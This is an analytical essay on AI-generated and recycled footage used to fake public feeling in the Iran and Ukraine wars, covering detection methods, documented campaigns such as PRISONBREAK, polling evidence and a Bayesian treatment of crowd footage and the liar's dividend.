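There is little sign that the policy worked quickly. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026), an AFP story published about two weeks later, quotes Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, as saying that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI war content. One paid account ignored Bier's request to label a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames, and the video passed two million views. X did not say how many accounts it had stopped paying. These observations cover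 the first two weeks and include no count of fakes before and after the policy began, so it may have had a modest effect.

X relies partly on Community Notes to find violations. Volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X cannot assign these volunteers to a crisis as it can its own staff. In the first weeks of the war, users wrote more than 5,000 notes that referred to AI. Such notes made up about 7% to 8% of all notes over two months, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The Brookings count is rough, because it includes accusations that may be wrong and its search terms included "bot", "bard" and "palm", which can appear in notes unrelated to AI. Brookings also found that raters judged a falling share of notes helpful.

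In August X announced that it was ending the payment programme that the rule applied to. Pavithran, in *New rules revealed*, reports that the replacement rewards original content and requires applicants to have had at least five million organic impressions (roughly, views without paid promotion) in three months. It is unclear whether the March rule carries over, and a forger could argue that an AI-generated clip is original. In November X was testing labels that would show whether and how a user had used AI in a post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that the company was relying more on automatic tagging because it is faster, and warns that false positives could be a problem.

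### Old footage with a new caption

A forger may not need AI, because old footage can be passed off as new. During the 2026 war, X users presented a 2015 warehouse explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin as an attack in the war. Footage of an Iranian march from several years ago could be misused in the same way to misrepresent current public feeling. The crowd and its anger would be real, and only the date would be false. In the first weeks of the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, AI-generated material was a small fraction of the misleading content online, and reused footage was much more common.

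Investigators need different methods for the two kinds of fake. A reverse image search can find an earlier copy of an old picture, but a newly generated one has no earlier copy, which Meier counts among the advantages of synthetic images for a military deceiver. An AI detector, by contrast, can mislead people about old footage. It can correctly classify the old march as genuine, and a careless reader may take this as confirmation of the caption.

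### Checking a clip

Investigators usually begin by looking and listening for flaws. Tuquero recommends checking for inconsistent lighting, distorted text, unnatural textures, unintelligible voices and backgrounds that are too quiet. These signs stop working as models improve. In March, Tuquero could still suggest that a clip of eight seconds or less might come from Google's Veo generator, but by November clip length was little help. People also find apparent flaws in genuine material. Some users decided that a real, low-quality video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was AI-generated because he seemed to have six fingers.

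Investigators use geolocation to work out where a video was filmed, comparing buildings, signs and other features with maps and satellite images. It easily exposes an invented street but is less useful when a model has generated the scene from photographs of a real one. Even a correct location does not prove that the march took place there. Investigators would then look for other videos, since thousands of marchers should produce many from different angles. But an internet shutdown can prevent real marchers from posting, and a forger can generate a second angle. In the 2026 war, commercial satellite companies were also restricting images of the Middle East.

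A classifier is a program trained on genuine and generated material to recognise statistical differences between the two. Some classifiers analyse fine detail within a frame, and others analyse changes between frames. Gazis and colleagues consider poor performance on material from unfamiliar generators the central unsolved problem in the field. A new model may not leave the traces that a classifier has learned, and platforms can obscure those traces by compressing and resizing a video. A single published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will work on a new video.

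Even a good classifier can raise many false alarms if most of the footage is genuine. Suppose it detects 90% of generated clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 80 of 1,000 clips are generated, it would flag 72 of them along with 46 genuine clips, so about four in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

Chatbots are unreliable for detecting synthetic media. X's Grok told users that many AI-generated war images were real and flagged videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes.

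Watermarks are more dependable where they exist. Google adds SynthID, an invisible pattern that its software can recognise, to every video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Finding the pattern is strong evidence that Google's AI made or altered the video, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that the video is real. The forger may have used another company's model, and people who run an open-weights model on their own computers can usually leave any watermark out. Some forgers are careless even with visible marks, and fake images of captured American soldiers circulated with the Gemini logo still in the corner.

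Provenance metadata is a record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically so that anyone can detect later tampering. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, told the Reuters Institute that most phones do not sign images, most AI models do not add the record and most platforms do not display it. Alimardani concluded that provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the Iran war. Users can also remove the metadata, and a protester in a police state may have good reason to do so. Even an intact record does not show whether a crowd in a genuine video gathered willingly.

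### Crowds and known faces

An investigator who suspects a deepfake of a president can compare the voice, face and movements with hours of genuine recordings, and the president's staff may know where he was that day. PolitiFact made a similar comparison for the USS Abraham Lincoln and found that the lines on the ship's deck did not match those in real photographs.

Investigators have no authentic recordings of a crowd of strangers to compare with suspect footage. Many detection methods are also less useful for crowds. Blending one person's face into footage of another can leave traces around the edges of the face, but a wholly generated crowd has no such edges, and its faces may be too small to examine. A street interview shows a larger face, but failing to find an anonymous passer-by in a city of millions is weak evidence that the person does not exist. Investigators therefore have to check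 the event instead of the people, using other witnesses, the weather, traffic and any available satellite images.

It is also hard to prove that a genuine image of a crowd is real. An X user claimed that a New York Times photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran was AI-generated. The photograph was authentic, and the best evidence was that a photojournalist had been there and taken it. Many displays of public feeling during a war have no such witness.

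Exposing a fake crowd also leaves viewers less certain of the truth than exposing a fake speech does. Once investigators show that a president's surrender speech is a deepfake, viewers can check what he has actually said. But viewers who learn that a peace march is AI-generated still do not know whether the city's people want peace.

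## Fabricated public feeling in the Iran and Ukraine wars

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people on social media shared AI-generated scenes of Iranian crowds saying they loved Israel and Israeli crowds begging Iran for forgiveness. Williams, who debunked the fake crowd chanting "we love Israel", noted that most of the war's AI fakes showed explosions and combat. Fake crowds were less common, but they are the fakes that bear on public resolve.

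### Cheering and begging crowds in June 2025

The Indian fact-checker BOOM investigated three of these clips in *Viral Videos Of Israelis Apologising To Iran Are AI Generated* (2025). Geo Fact Check, from Pakistan, investigated one in *AI generated video shows fake protest in Israel asking Pakistan for help*, and VERA Files, from the Philippines, investigated one in *Clip of ‘news report,’ protest on Iran’s surrender to Israel FAKE* (2025).

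| What the clip shows | Earliest source found | Reported views | Main evidence that it is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranians chant "we love Israel" | A TikTok user who labelled it AI | None given | A marcher's arm snaps backwards and a head floats free |
| Israelis, including a soldier, plead with Iran (three clips) | For one clip, a TikTok account full of similar videos | None given | Detection tools, and a Google Veo watermark on one clip |
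| Israelis ask Pakistan to stop Iran's attacks | A post on X | 96,600 | Detection tools, and no news outlet reported the rally |
| Iranians apologise to Israel after a surrender | A TikTok user who labelled it AI | 2 million on one Facebook page | A detection tool, and a newsreader whose lips do not match the words |

On 23 June, a Filipino-owned Facebook page posted a 14-second clip in which a newsreader announces that Iran has officially surrendered. A vast crowd waving Iranian flags then tells Israel that it wants peace and is sorry. Iran had not surrendered, and its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had rejected American calls to do so a few days earlier. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

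VERA Files found copies of the clip on two YouTube channels. One channel had captioned it "fake news", and the other's copy still showed the TikTok user's AI label in the corner. Facebook viewers may never have seen either warning. The post drew 28,000 reactions and 1,400 comments, but these figures do not show how many people believed it, and some people may have shared it as a joke.

The Israeli clip about Pakistan seems to have been aimed at Pakistanis. iVerify Pakistan's *Videos of Iranian armed forces thanking Pakistan for support against Israel* exposed a companion video of a fake rally in Tehran, where Iranians thank Pakistan. In both, a foreign crowd treats Pakistan as a decisive power, which might please Pakistani viewers whichever side they favoured. An intelligence analyst who took the Israeli clip as a sign of Israeli despair would be reading a lot into a video that may have been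 made to flatter a third country.

People also misused genuine footage to show Iranians welcoming the attack. *Deceptive footage fuels Iran-Israel conflict narratives* (Williams, 2025) traced a video of Iranians supposedly dancing in celebration of Israeli strikes to a fire festival that March. A second video, of people dancing in a traffic jam, dated from 2023. The woman in a third was a Georgian influencer with no connection to Iran. An observer who saw these videos alongside the AI-generated chant might have thought that several independent pieces of evidence showed Iranians welcoming the attack.

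Some creators did not intend to deceive. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of cheap AI content on social media, describes an Instagram video of realistic street interviews with Iranians after an imagined fall of the regime. The creator called it satire in the description and included the hashtag "#ai", but the video lacked the label that Instagram's owner, Meta, requires. If someone downloaded and reposted the video, the new post would not include the original description.

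The fact-checkers traced the crowd clips to ordinary accounts and did not report that any official had shared them. Iranian officials and state media much more readily promoted fakes of military success. They claimed for weeks that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighter jets, a claim illustrated with AI-generated wreckage, and state television withdrew it only on 10 July, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an analysis by Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada.

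### The PRISONBREAK network

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented the clearest case of a covert campaign to fake Iranian public feeling. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) describe a network of more than 50 fake X profiles that they call PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the profiles in 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. They posted mostly during Middle Eastern office hours and urged Iranians to overthrow the government.

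On 15 June, two days into the war, the accounts told Iranians to withdraw their money and shared videos of restless queues at cash machines. At least two of the posts had signs of AI generation, such as a body that blurs and loses its shape. From 20 to 22 June, the accounts urged people to go out on their balconies at 8 p.m. and shout "Death to Khamenei", an established form of protest in Iran. They posted at least nine videos of people supposedly doing this. The posts had 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than usual for the network.

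Almost all of these videos were of low quality, and they did not show anyone shouting. In some, the operators had reused other people's recordings. VOA Farsi, an American-funded broadcaster, had shared a video of chanting on 17 June. One PRISONBREAK account posted a copy on 23 June, saying it came from its owner's neighbourhood, and another had already put a shortened version of the same sound over different footage. Someone counting the neighbourhoods where people chanted would have counted this one recording three times. Fittarelli and colleagues could not confirm that the original recordings were authentic.

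This kind of forgery needs very little AI. Footage of a dark street with some shouting is enough, and it has no faces or flags for a fact-checker to examine.

The campaign was most ambitious on 23 June, when Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m., and at 12:05 a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of the prison's entrance exploding. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. Most of these posts reached hardly anyone, though one had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Fittarelli and colleagues report that the network failed to bring people to the prison.

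They think the network's most likely operator is an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. The video's timing suggests that whoever made it knew about the strike in advance. They judge American involvement less consistent with the evidence, and say they cannot attribute the network conclusively.

The explosion video was much more successful than the appeals to the public. Several international news outlets republished it, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, posted it on X. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, report that the video used still images of the gates from a 2021 article. It is unclear whether Saar knew the video was fake, but he passed it on as real, and his government had probably commissioned it. However, the video showed a precise strike, not a popular uprising.

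The operators seem to have wanted to start a revolt, not to mislead foreign governments about whether one was coming. But they also tagged BBC Persian, VOA Farsi and the exile broadcaster Iran International in their videos, presumably hoping for coverage. If a broadcaster had reported the chanting, officials in Washington or Jerusalem unaware of the network could have believed it was real chanting in Tehran.

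A related campaign faked support for Reza Pahlavi, son of the last Shah, as an alternative to the regime. The Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker found an Israeli-funded network of invented Persian speakers who promoted him, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*. Such fake supporters could lead a foreign government to think that a successor with a real following was ready to take over.

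### Protest clips in January 2026

In January 2026 Iranians held the largest protests since the founding of the Islamic Republic in 1979. The government cut off the internet and, according to human rights groups, killed thousands of people. AI-generated videos spread while genuine footage was scarce. Chopra (2026) reports in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, identified seven such videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Supporters and opponents of the regime had both made some of them.

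One fake AI video shows a protester changing a street sign to "Trump St" while others cheer. US-based opponents of the Iranian regime posted clips like this on X and TikTok. Iran International had reported one genuine case of Iranians renaming a street after Trump, but The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the fakes made such acts look like "a widespread, nationwide phenomenon". One of the TikTok videos was labelled as AI-generated in small lettering.

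The genuine protests were strong evidence that many Iranians wanted to be rid of their government, but much weaker evidence that Iranians would welcome American bombs, because people can hate their rulers and still rally against a foreign attack. The fake street signs, though silly, matter because they supplied false evidence of that welcome when Donald Trump was threatening to intervene on the protesters' behalf.

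Another fake exaggerated the size of the protests. The video shows an enormous crowd marching at night with lit phones, and one caption said the government had switched off the street lights to hide the marchers. One copy had more than 750,000 views. The woman who posted the video on Instagram said openly that she had made it with AI because the protests inspired her. DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026) reports that her post had more than 60 million views. Many people who reposted the video left out her explanation.

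Supporters of the government shared videos of fake counter-rallies. In one, a huge crowd carries a giant Iranian flag, and a person seems to emerge from the cloth. Versions circulated with captions in Hindi and Arabic, so at least some of the intended viewers were foreigners.

Iran's government also held real rallies. Observers could confirm these because state media and international photo agencies covered them, but the blackout made the spontaneous protests very hard to confirm. Farhad Souzanchi, the editor of Factnameh, told DW that the authorities gave rally participants placards, protection and transport. Such crowds are therefore weak evidence of public support, even when they are real.

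Some of the misleading material was again old footage. AFP's fact-checkers traced one supposed Iranian demonstration to Greece, and a clip of a protester tearing down an Iranian flag to Nepal.

### The war that began on 28 February 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, far more AI material appeared than in the previous June. The New York Times counted over 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (2026) describes invented explosions, streets ruined in attacks that never happened, and nonexistent soldiers protesting against the war.

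The clips of soldiers come closest to a fabricated display of public feeling. A separate clip of a weeping American soldier had more than 4 million views by 2 March, according to *Is the video showing US soldier crying after Iran missile attack real?*, a fact-check by the entertainment news site MEAWW. Such clips are about the morale of troops, not of the population, but a viewer could easily conclude from them that Americans would not put up with a long war.

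Other counts suggest that fakes of this kind were a small part of the total. NewsGuard had identified 169 false claims about the war by 13 November. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, report that the claims overwhelmingly favoured Iran, but Iranian state media originated only a handful of them. The three examples they describe in detail concern an inscription on a missile, the supposed death of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and an aircraft carrier. Lahiri (2026) reports that NewsGuard found 18 false war claims by Iran in the war's first week, including invented battlefield victories.

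Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers the first week of the Iran war on four platforms. Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found three main pro-Iranian themes: that Iran was hitting its targets, that its military was powerful and advanced, and that it had tricked its enemies into bombing decoys. None of these themes concerns what Iranians, Israelis or Americans felt.

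These counts suggest at most that fakes of public feeling were a minority, and probably a small one. They cannot be used to estimate the share numerically because NewsGuard publishes only a selection of its 169 claims, and Cyabra sorted posts by their military message, so a crowd could appear in any of its themes.

Cyabra's figures for reach also need care. Its headline figure is more than 145 million views for over 37,000 pieces of content. The summary calls all of this content AI-generated or manipulated, but a later page says it promoted Iran's narrative, which could include genuine posts by people who sympathised with Iran. Cyabra attributes about 18 million "potential views" to content from fake accounts, roughly an eighth of the headline figure. Cyabra sells protection from fake accounts, so it has some interest in the larger number.

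People used even footage of uncertain origin to argue about what Iranians felt. After the first strikes killed Khamenei, a video circulated of a crowd said to be demanding revenge. MEAWW's *Is video showing Iranian mourners calling for revenge over Khamenei's death real?* quotes a Reddit user who used it to counter claims that Iranians were celebrating his death. Some Iranians could have wanted revenge while others celebrated.

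### Iranian accounts posing as Westerners

Iran also ran covert accounts, some of which posed as citizens of countries it wanted to influence. Researchers at Clemson University linked one network to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's regime. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) describe accounts that posed as Scottish and Irish people. The accounts posted pictures of Scottish landscapes, supported independence from the United Kingdom and criticised the British government. After building a following, they switched to pro-Iranian messages about the war.

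This method is slower than generating a crowd. Each account imitates a neighbour with a settled personality and views on local politics, so its later posts about Iran look to followers like one more opinion from someone they already know.

The operators could also build on real public feeling. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the American think tank CSIS, examines Iranian messages on the social network Bluesky that appealed to Americans' weariness of long wars. Because many Americans did feel this way, an observer could not safely dismiss every anti-war post as Iranian. Iran's own analysts could have overestimated how quickly the United States would give up if they measured American opinion by counting posts and another part of their government was writing some of those posts under American names.

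### The Zelensky surrender video

Researchers regarded a video from the war in Ukraine as the first deepfake used in an armed conflict, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's invasion, hackers placed the video on a Ukrainian news website. It showed President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video ran for about a minute and also circulated on social media. Michigan Public (2022) reported that nobody yet knew who had made it.

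The Zelensky deepfake failed almost at once. Ukrainian officials had been warning about such videos for weeks, and military intelligence had released a video about them earlier that month. The broadcaster Ukraine 24 announced that the clip was fake, and Zelensky posted a genuine video with the caption "We are at home and defending Ukraine" (Snopes, *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*, 2022). John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast".

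A few days later the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing surrender. Its maker had altered the mouth in a genuine Kremlin video. Sternenko soon admitted that it was fake and boasted that it was better than the Zelensky one, according to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*.

Both videos showed a leader's decision, not a population's mood, so there was someone who could deny them.

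### Artificial soldiers and passers-by

By late 2025, invented Ukrainians had become a regular part of the war's propaganda. In November 2025, the news agency AFP documented AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering around Pokrovsk, an eastern city under Russian attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026). The battle there was going badly for Ukraine at the time, so individual surrenders were plausible.

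One of the most persistent fakes, online since 2025, shows a sobbing 23-year-old man who says he is being sent to the front and does not want to die. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) found an X account presenting the video as real at the end of August 2026, and concluded that its maker had probably used the likeness of a streamer based in Russia. People can present an undated clip as new evidence of despair for as long as the war lasts.

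The Ukrainian outlet Hromadske worked with the analytics firm LetsData and the Molfar Intelligence Institute to investigate three videos from the spring of 2026. In the first, posted on TikTok on 30 April and viewed 425,000 times, an artificial soldier says that Zelensky will not stop the war until nobody is left. In the second, posted on TikTok the next day and viewed 557,000 times, an artificial rabbi says that draft dodgers should lose their citizenship and that Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians", which plays on antisemitic beliefs about who controls the country. In the third, posted on Facebook on 7 May and viewed more than 915,000 times, an artificial soldier says he has not been home for two years and asks whether his sacrifice is necessary if "they" are building a third house on the French Riviera.

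LetsData calls such characters synthetic authoritative figures, because each belongs to a group with special standing to speak. A soldier who says the war is pointless is harder to call a coward than a student who says so. Molfar notes that the characters have no names, ranks or units, and that dozens of new or empty accounts often post the same video at once. These signs suggest an organised campaign but do not show who paid for it.

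Another series imitates street interviews in which "ordinary Ukrainians" say that they want the war to end at any cost and that their government is preventing this. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading new series of AI videos imitating "street interviews with Ukrainians"* reports a warning from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation that the characters give almost identical answers. In Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos*, the centre describes similar clips in which people oppose mobilisation and say there is no need to retake occupied land. The centre attributes both series to Russia. Detection tools can show that a video is synthetic but not who ordered it, and the centre belongs to one of the two governments at war. Russia is still a reasonable suspect because the answers closely match its demands.

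Everyone in the interviews agrees, which should make an analyst suspicious even without a detector. In any real sample of passers-by, some people disagree, refuse to talk or change the subject. When nobody does, either the editor discarded most of the answers or the interviews never took place.

In July 2026, experts in recognising AI images said that the fakes were becoming more realistic and were meant to influence both Ukrainians and their allies, according to CNA's *AI造假戰爭影片逼真 俄羅斯藉此動搖烏克蘭士氣* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Interfax-Ukraine's *Videos, allegedly featuring famous Hollywood actors calling for pressure on Ukraine, AI-generated* (2026) describes AI-generated videos from February that year, which appeared to show Hollywood actors calling for pressure on Ukraine to accept peace on Russia's terms.

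### The lawmakers' deepfakes of August 2026

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian members of parliament calling for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard found that the clips had about 130,000 views in two weeks. The German technology site The Decoder reported the finding, and gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) summarised that report.

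The clips' 130,000 views are few by the standards of this war, though the summary presents them as a sign of how quickly a fake can find a sizeable audience. Each of the three spring videos had more than three times as many. Even if every one of the 130,000 views had come from a different person in Ukraine, the clips would have reached well under 1% of the population. Some viewers of pro-Kremlin channels were presumably Russians, who could have taken the clips as a sign that Ukraine was close to giving in.

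A legislator's call for surrender is more informative than a passer-by's, because a real one could end a Ukrainian politician's career. A forger might therefore choose to fake a legislator, even though the real legislator can deny it. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, exposed an earlier deepfake of Rostyslav Shurma, a former official in the president's office. The fake mixed Russian phrases with Ukrainian sentences.

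The lawmakers' clips were one of many campaigns. Detector Media (2026) recorded 13 Russian disinformation campaigns from 19 to 25 August. One used a fabricated video from a railway station in Dnipro to convince people that men of conscription age could not evacuate.

### What Ukrainians told pollsters

In March 2022, when a fake video showed Zelensky ordering a surrender, the Ukrainian polling firm Rating found that about nine in ten Ukrainians believed their country could repel the invasion. The forged order therefore contradicted nearly all the other evidence of Ukrainian resolve available to observers.

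Ukrainian opinion had changed a great deal by the time the weeping soldiers appeared. Gallup found in 2022 that 73% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory. In July 2025 only 24% did, while 69% wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. An AI-generated passer-by who says it is time for talks is expressing a view that most Ukrainians shared.

But wanting negotiations does not mean accepting any terms. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in the autumn of 2025, about six in ten Ukrainians said they were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary, and just over half rejected giving up territory. The fakes are most misleading about what terms Ukrainians would accept. A Russian official who relied on them would be right that Ukrainians were tired but could badly overestimate how much they would concede.

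The polls have the usual wartime weaknesses, and they predate the lawmakers' deepfakes by many months. CNA headlines from 2026 give some hints about later opinion. One from May reports that nearly 60% of Ukrainians did not believe the United States would help them again, and that scholars feared this would reduce support for peace talks. Another, from July, reports street protests over the defence minister's departure. Ukrainians were clearly willing to criticise their government in public, but neither report shows that they wanted to surrender to Russia.

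### Whether any official acted on the fakes

Several of the Iranian clips began as openly labelled AI videos and became deceptive when someone else reposted them without the label, which makes it hard to say who was responsible. PRISONBREAK is the one case in which investigators have documented in detail a covert organisation that both made and spread displays of public feeling. Most of its posts had a small audience, and its call for people to gather at Evin failed.

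Officials did respond to some of the fakes, but these were decisions about publicity. Zelensky answered a deepfake of himself, Ukraine's counter-disinformation centre issues warnings about artificial interviews, and Saar posted the Evin video. The investigations record what people posted, how many views it had and why it was false. They were not meant to establish whether an intelligence service had included a fake crowd in a briefing. Finding that out would take documents or testimony from inside a government, which historians usually get decades later. NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) is the nearest evidence so far, but the Financial Times report it relays is about faked Russian advances rather than public feeling.

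The clips from January 2026 show why even good documents might not settle the question. About six weeks after they appeared, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Trump urged regime change. Suppose a memo showed that an American official had predicted Iranians would rise up once the bombing began. The official could have got the idea from "Trump St", the real protests (the largest in nearly half a century), or exiles, or could have believed it long before anyone generated a video.

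## How fakes, and false claims of fakery, change an estimate of resolve

Fakes make pro-war crowds appear more often when the public is not resolved, so seeing such a crowd is weaker evidence of resolve. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much weaker. The following example uses made-up probabilities.

### What one crowd is worth

Suppose a pro-war crowd gathers with probability 0.8 if the public is resolved and 0.2 if it is not. A crowd is then four times as likely if the public is resolved, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. An observer who sees a crowd multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. Even odds become 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If no crowd gathers, the likelihood ratio is one quarter, and even odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%.

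Observers who start from different beliefs can reasonably disagree after seeing the same crowd. One who starts with only a 10% chance that the public is resolved (odds of 1 to 9) ends at about 31% (odds of 4 to 9).

Suppose a convincing fake crowd now appears online half the time, whether or not the public is resolved. The fake affects what the observer sees only when no real crowd forms. The observer therefore sees a crowd with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if the public is resolved, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. After seeing a crowd, a careful observer who knows how common fakes are raises the estimated probability that the public is resolved from 50% to only 60%, while a naive observer who takes every crowd for real still raises it to 80%.

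Seeing no crowd is as informative as before, because its probability halves in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.8 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio is still one quarter, and the estimate still falls to 20%. But the observer now sees no crowd a quarter of the time instead of half.

Over many such cases, half of them with a resolved public, the careful observer's estimates average the correct 50%, and the naive observer's average 65%. Too much suspicion makes the estimates too low. If nobody is making fakes but an observer assumes they appear half the time, that observer's estimate is 60% after every real crowd and 40% on average.

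Analysts can also err by counting repeated footage of one event as independent evidence. Three independent crowds in three cities, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise even odds to 64 to 1, but three clips of the same crowd should raise them only to 4 to 1. The reused PRISONBREAK recording could have led an analyst into this error even if the original was genuine.

### When only irresolute states fake crowds

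A government whose people are exhausted has a good deal to gain from fake crowds, which a government with a resolved public may not need. The table starts from even odds that the public is resolved and compares four assumptions about faking.

| Fakes when no real crowd forms | Chance of seeing a crowd if resolved | Chance of seeing a crowd if irresolute | Estimate after a crowd | Estimate after no crowd |
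|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Half the time, in any state | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 75% of the time, in irresolute states only | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Always, in irresolute states only | 80% | 100% | 44% | 100% |

If irresolute states fake a crowd 75% of the time when no real one forms, an observer learns nothing about resolve from seeing either a crowd or an empty square. If they always fake one, a crowd is slight evidence against resolve, and an empty square proves that the public is resolved, because an irresolute state would have faked a crowd.

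Incentives give a reason to expect something like the 75% case. If irresolute states fake less often than that, a crowd makes a state look more resolute than an empty square does, so each of them gains by faking more. Above 75%, a crowd makes a state look less resolute, so they gain by faking less. If faking costs nothing and observers know how common it is, the footage becomes cheap talk.

In practice, analysts do not know what share of crowd footage is fake. Fact-checkers' counts do not show it, so analysts have to guess the most important number in the calculation. Evidence from other sources is less affected. For example, prisoners' accounts of how they came to enlist are as informative as before, however much crowd footage is faked.

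### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes are common. In the example where fakes appear half the time, one in three of the crowds an observer sees is fake, so a false claim that a real crowd is fake sounds plausible from the start.

A careful observer should ignore the denial unless the person making it knows something about the footage, because a government that dislikes a video has reason to call it fake whether or not it is. An observer who believes the denial might discard the video and return to 50%, or might conclude that the square was empty and drop to 20%. The drop to 20% is justified only if nobody fakes a crowd when a real one has gathered, but people sometimes do. *AI-Generated Image and Video Falsely Shared as Real Footage*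 (Pranpreeya, 2026) reports that an AI-generated image and video of Ali Khamenei's funeral circulated in July 2026 while news organisations were documenting large real crowds at the ceremonies.

A denial can also be useful when hardly anyone believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about war crimes trials, where a commander may claim that someone cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order. The claim can help the defence even if the judges don't accept it. In a war, a false denial might delay an assessment for only a few days while analysts check the footage, but a government may have to decide within those days.

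Most discussion of the liar's dividend concerns people denying evidence against themselves, as when a government dismisses film of its citizens' anti-war protests. During a war, people also dismiss evidence that helps the enemy. After an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026).

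### The Tehran rally

The best-known dispute about a crowd in this war began after Iran named Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader to succeed his dead father. On 15 March 2026, Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One that Iran had shown about 250,000 people in a square "saying how much they love Khamenei". He called this "totally AI generated" and said the rally never took place. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) contains the full exchange, and the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026) confirms that he meant the son.

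Photographers had recorded real crowds in Tehran on 9 March. Fortune (2026) published an Associated Press picture of a rally for Khamenei, and Arash Khamooshi photographed a vast crowd in Enghelab Square for the New York Times. TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation* reports that an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed Khamooshi's picture was suspicious because of its uniform grain and evenly spaced flags. The newspaper replied that the account had analysed a reposted copy and mistaken ordinary compression for tampering. Conservative commentators spread the accusation several days before Trump spoke, and it may have reached him, though nothing published shows that it did.

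Trump never identified the images he meant. Cai (2026) reports in *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* that Reuters searched briefly and found no Western report that gave a figure of 250,000. Trump could therefore have seen a synthetic clip. If he meant that no such crowd had gathered in support of Khamenei, the photographs contradict him, although they don't show how large the crowd was.

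He said he "was actually surprised" by the rally because he knew how much Iranians hated their leaders, and that he had "found out today" it was fake. If his account is accurate, the footage conflicted with his estimate of the Iranian public, he believed the footage for a few days, and a claim that it was fake then removed the conflict.

Trump had reason to call the rally fake whether or not he believed it, so his statement is only weak evidence that he did. He had called on Iranians to overthrow their government, and a reporter had just asked why they had not. He was also accusing American news organisations of spreading Iranian propaganda. His other statements about the war are further reason for caution. He said Iran's explosive-laden "kamikaze boats" did not exist, although Reuters had verified images of them attacking two tankers near Basra, according to Cai. He also accused the media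 of promoting fake video of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. The CNN fact-checker Dale, in *Trump’s barrage of false or unproven claims about the Iran war*, found that the White House could not name one American outlet that had done so.

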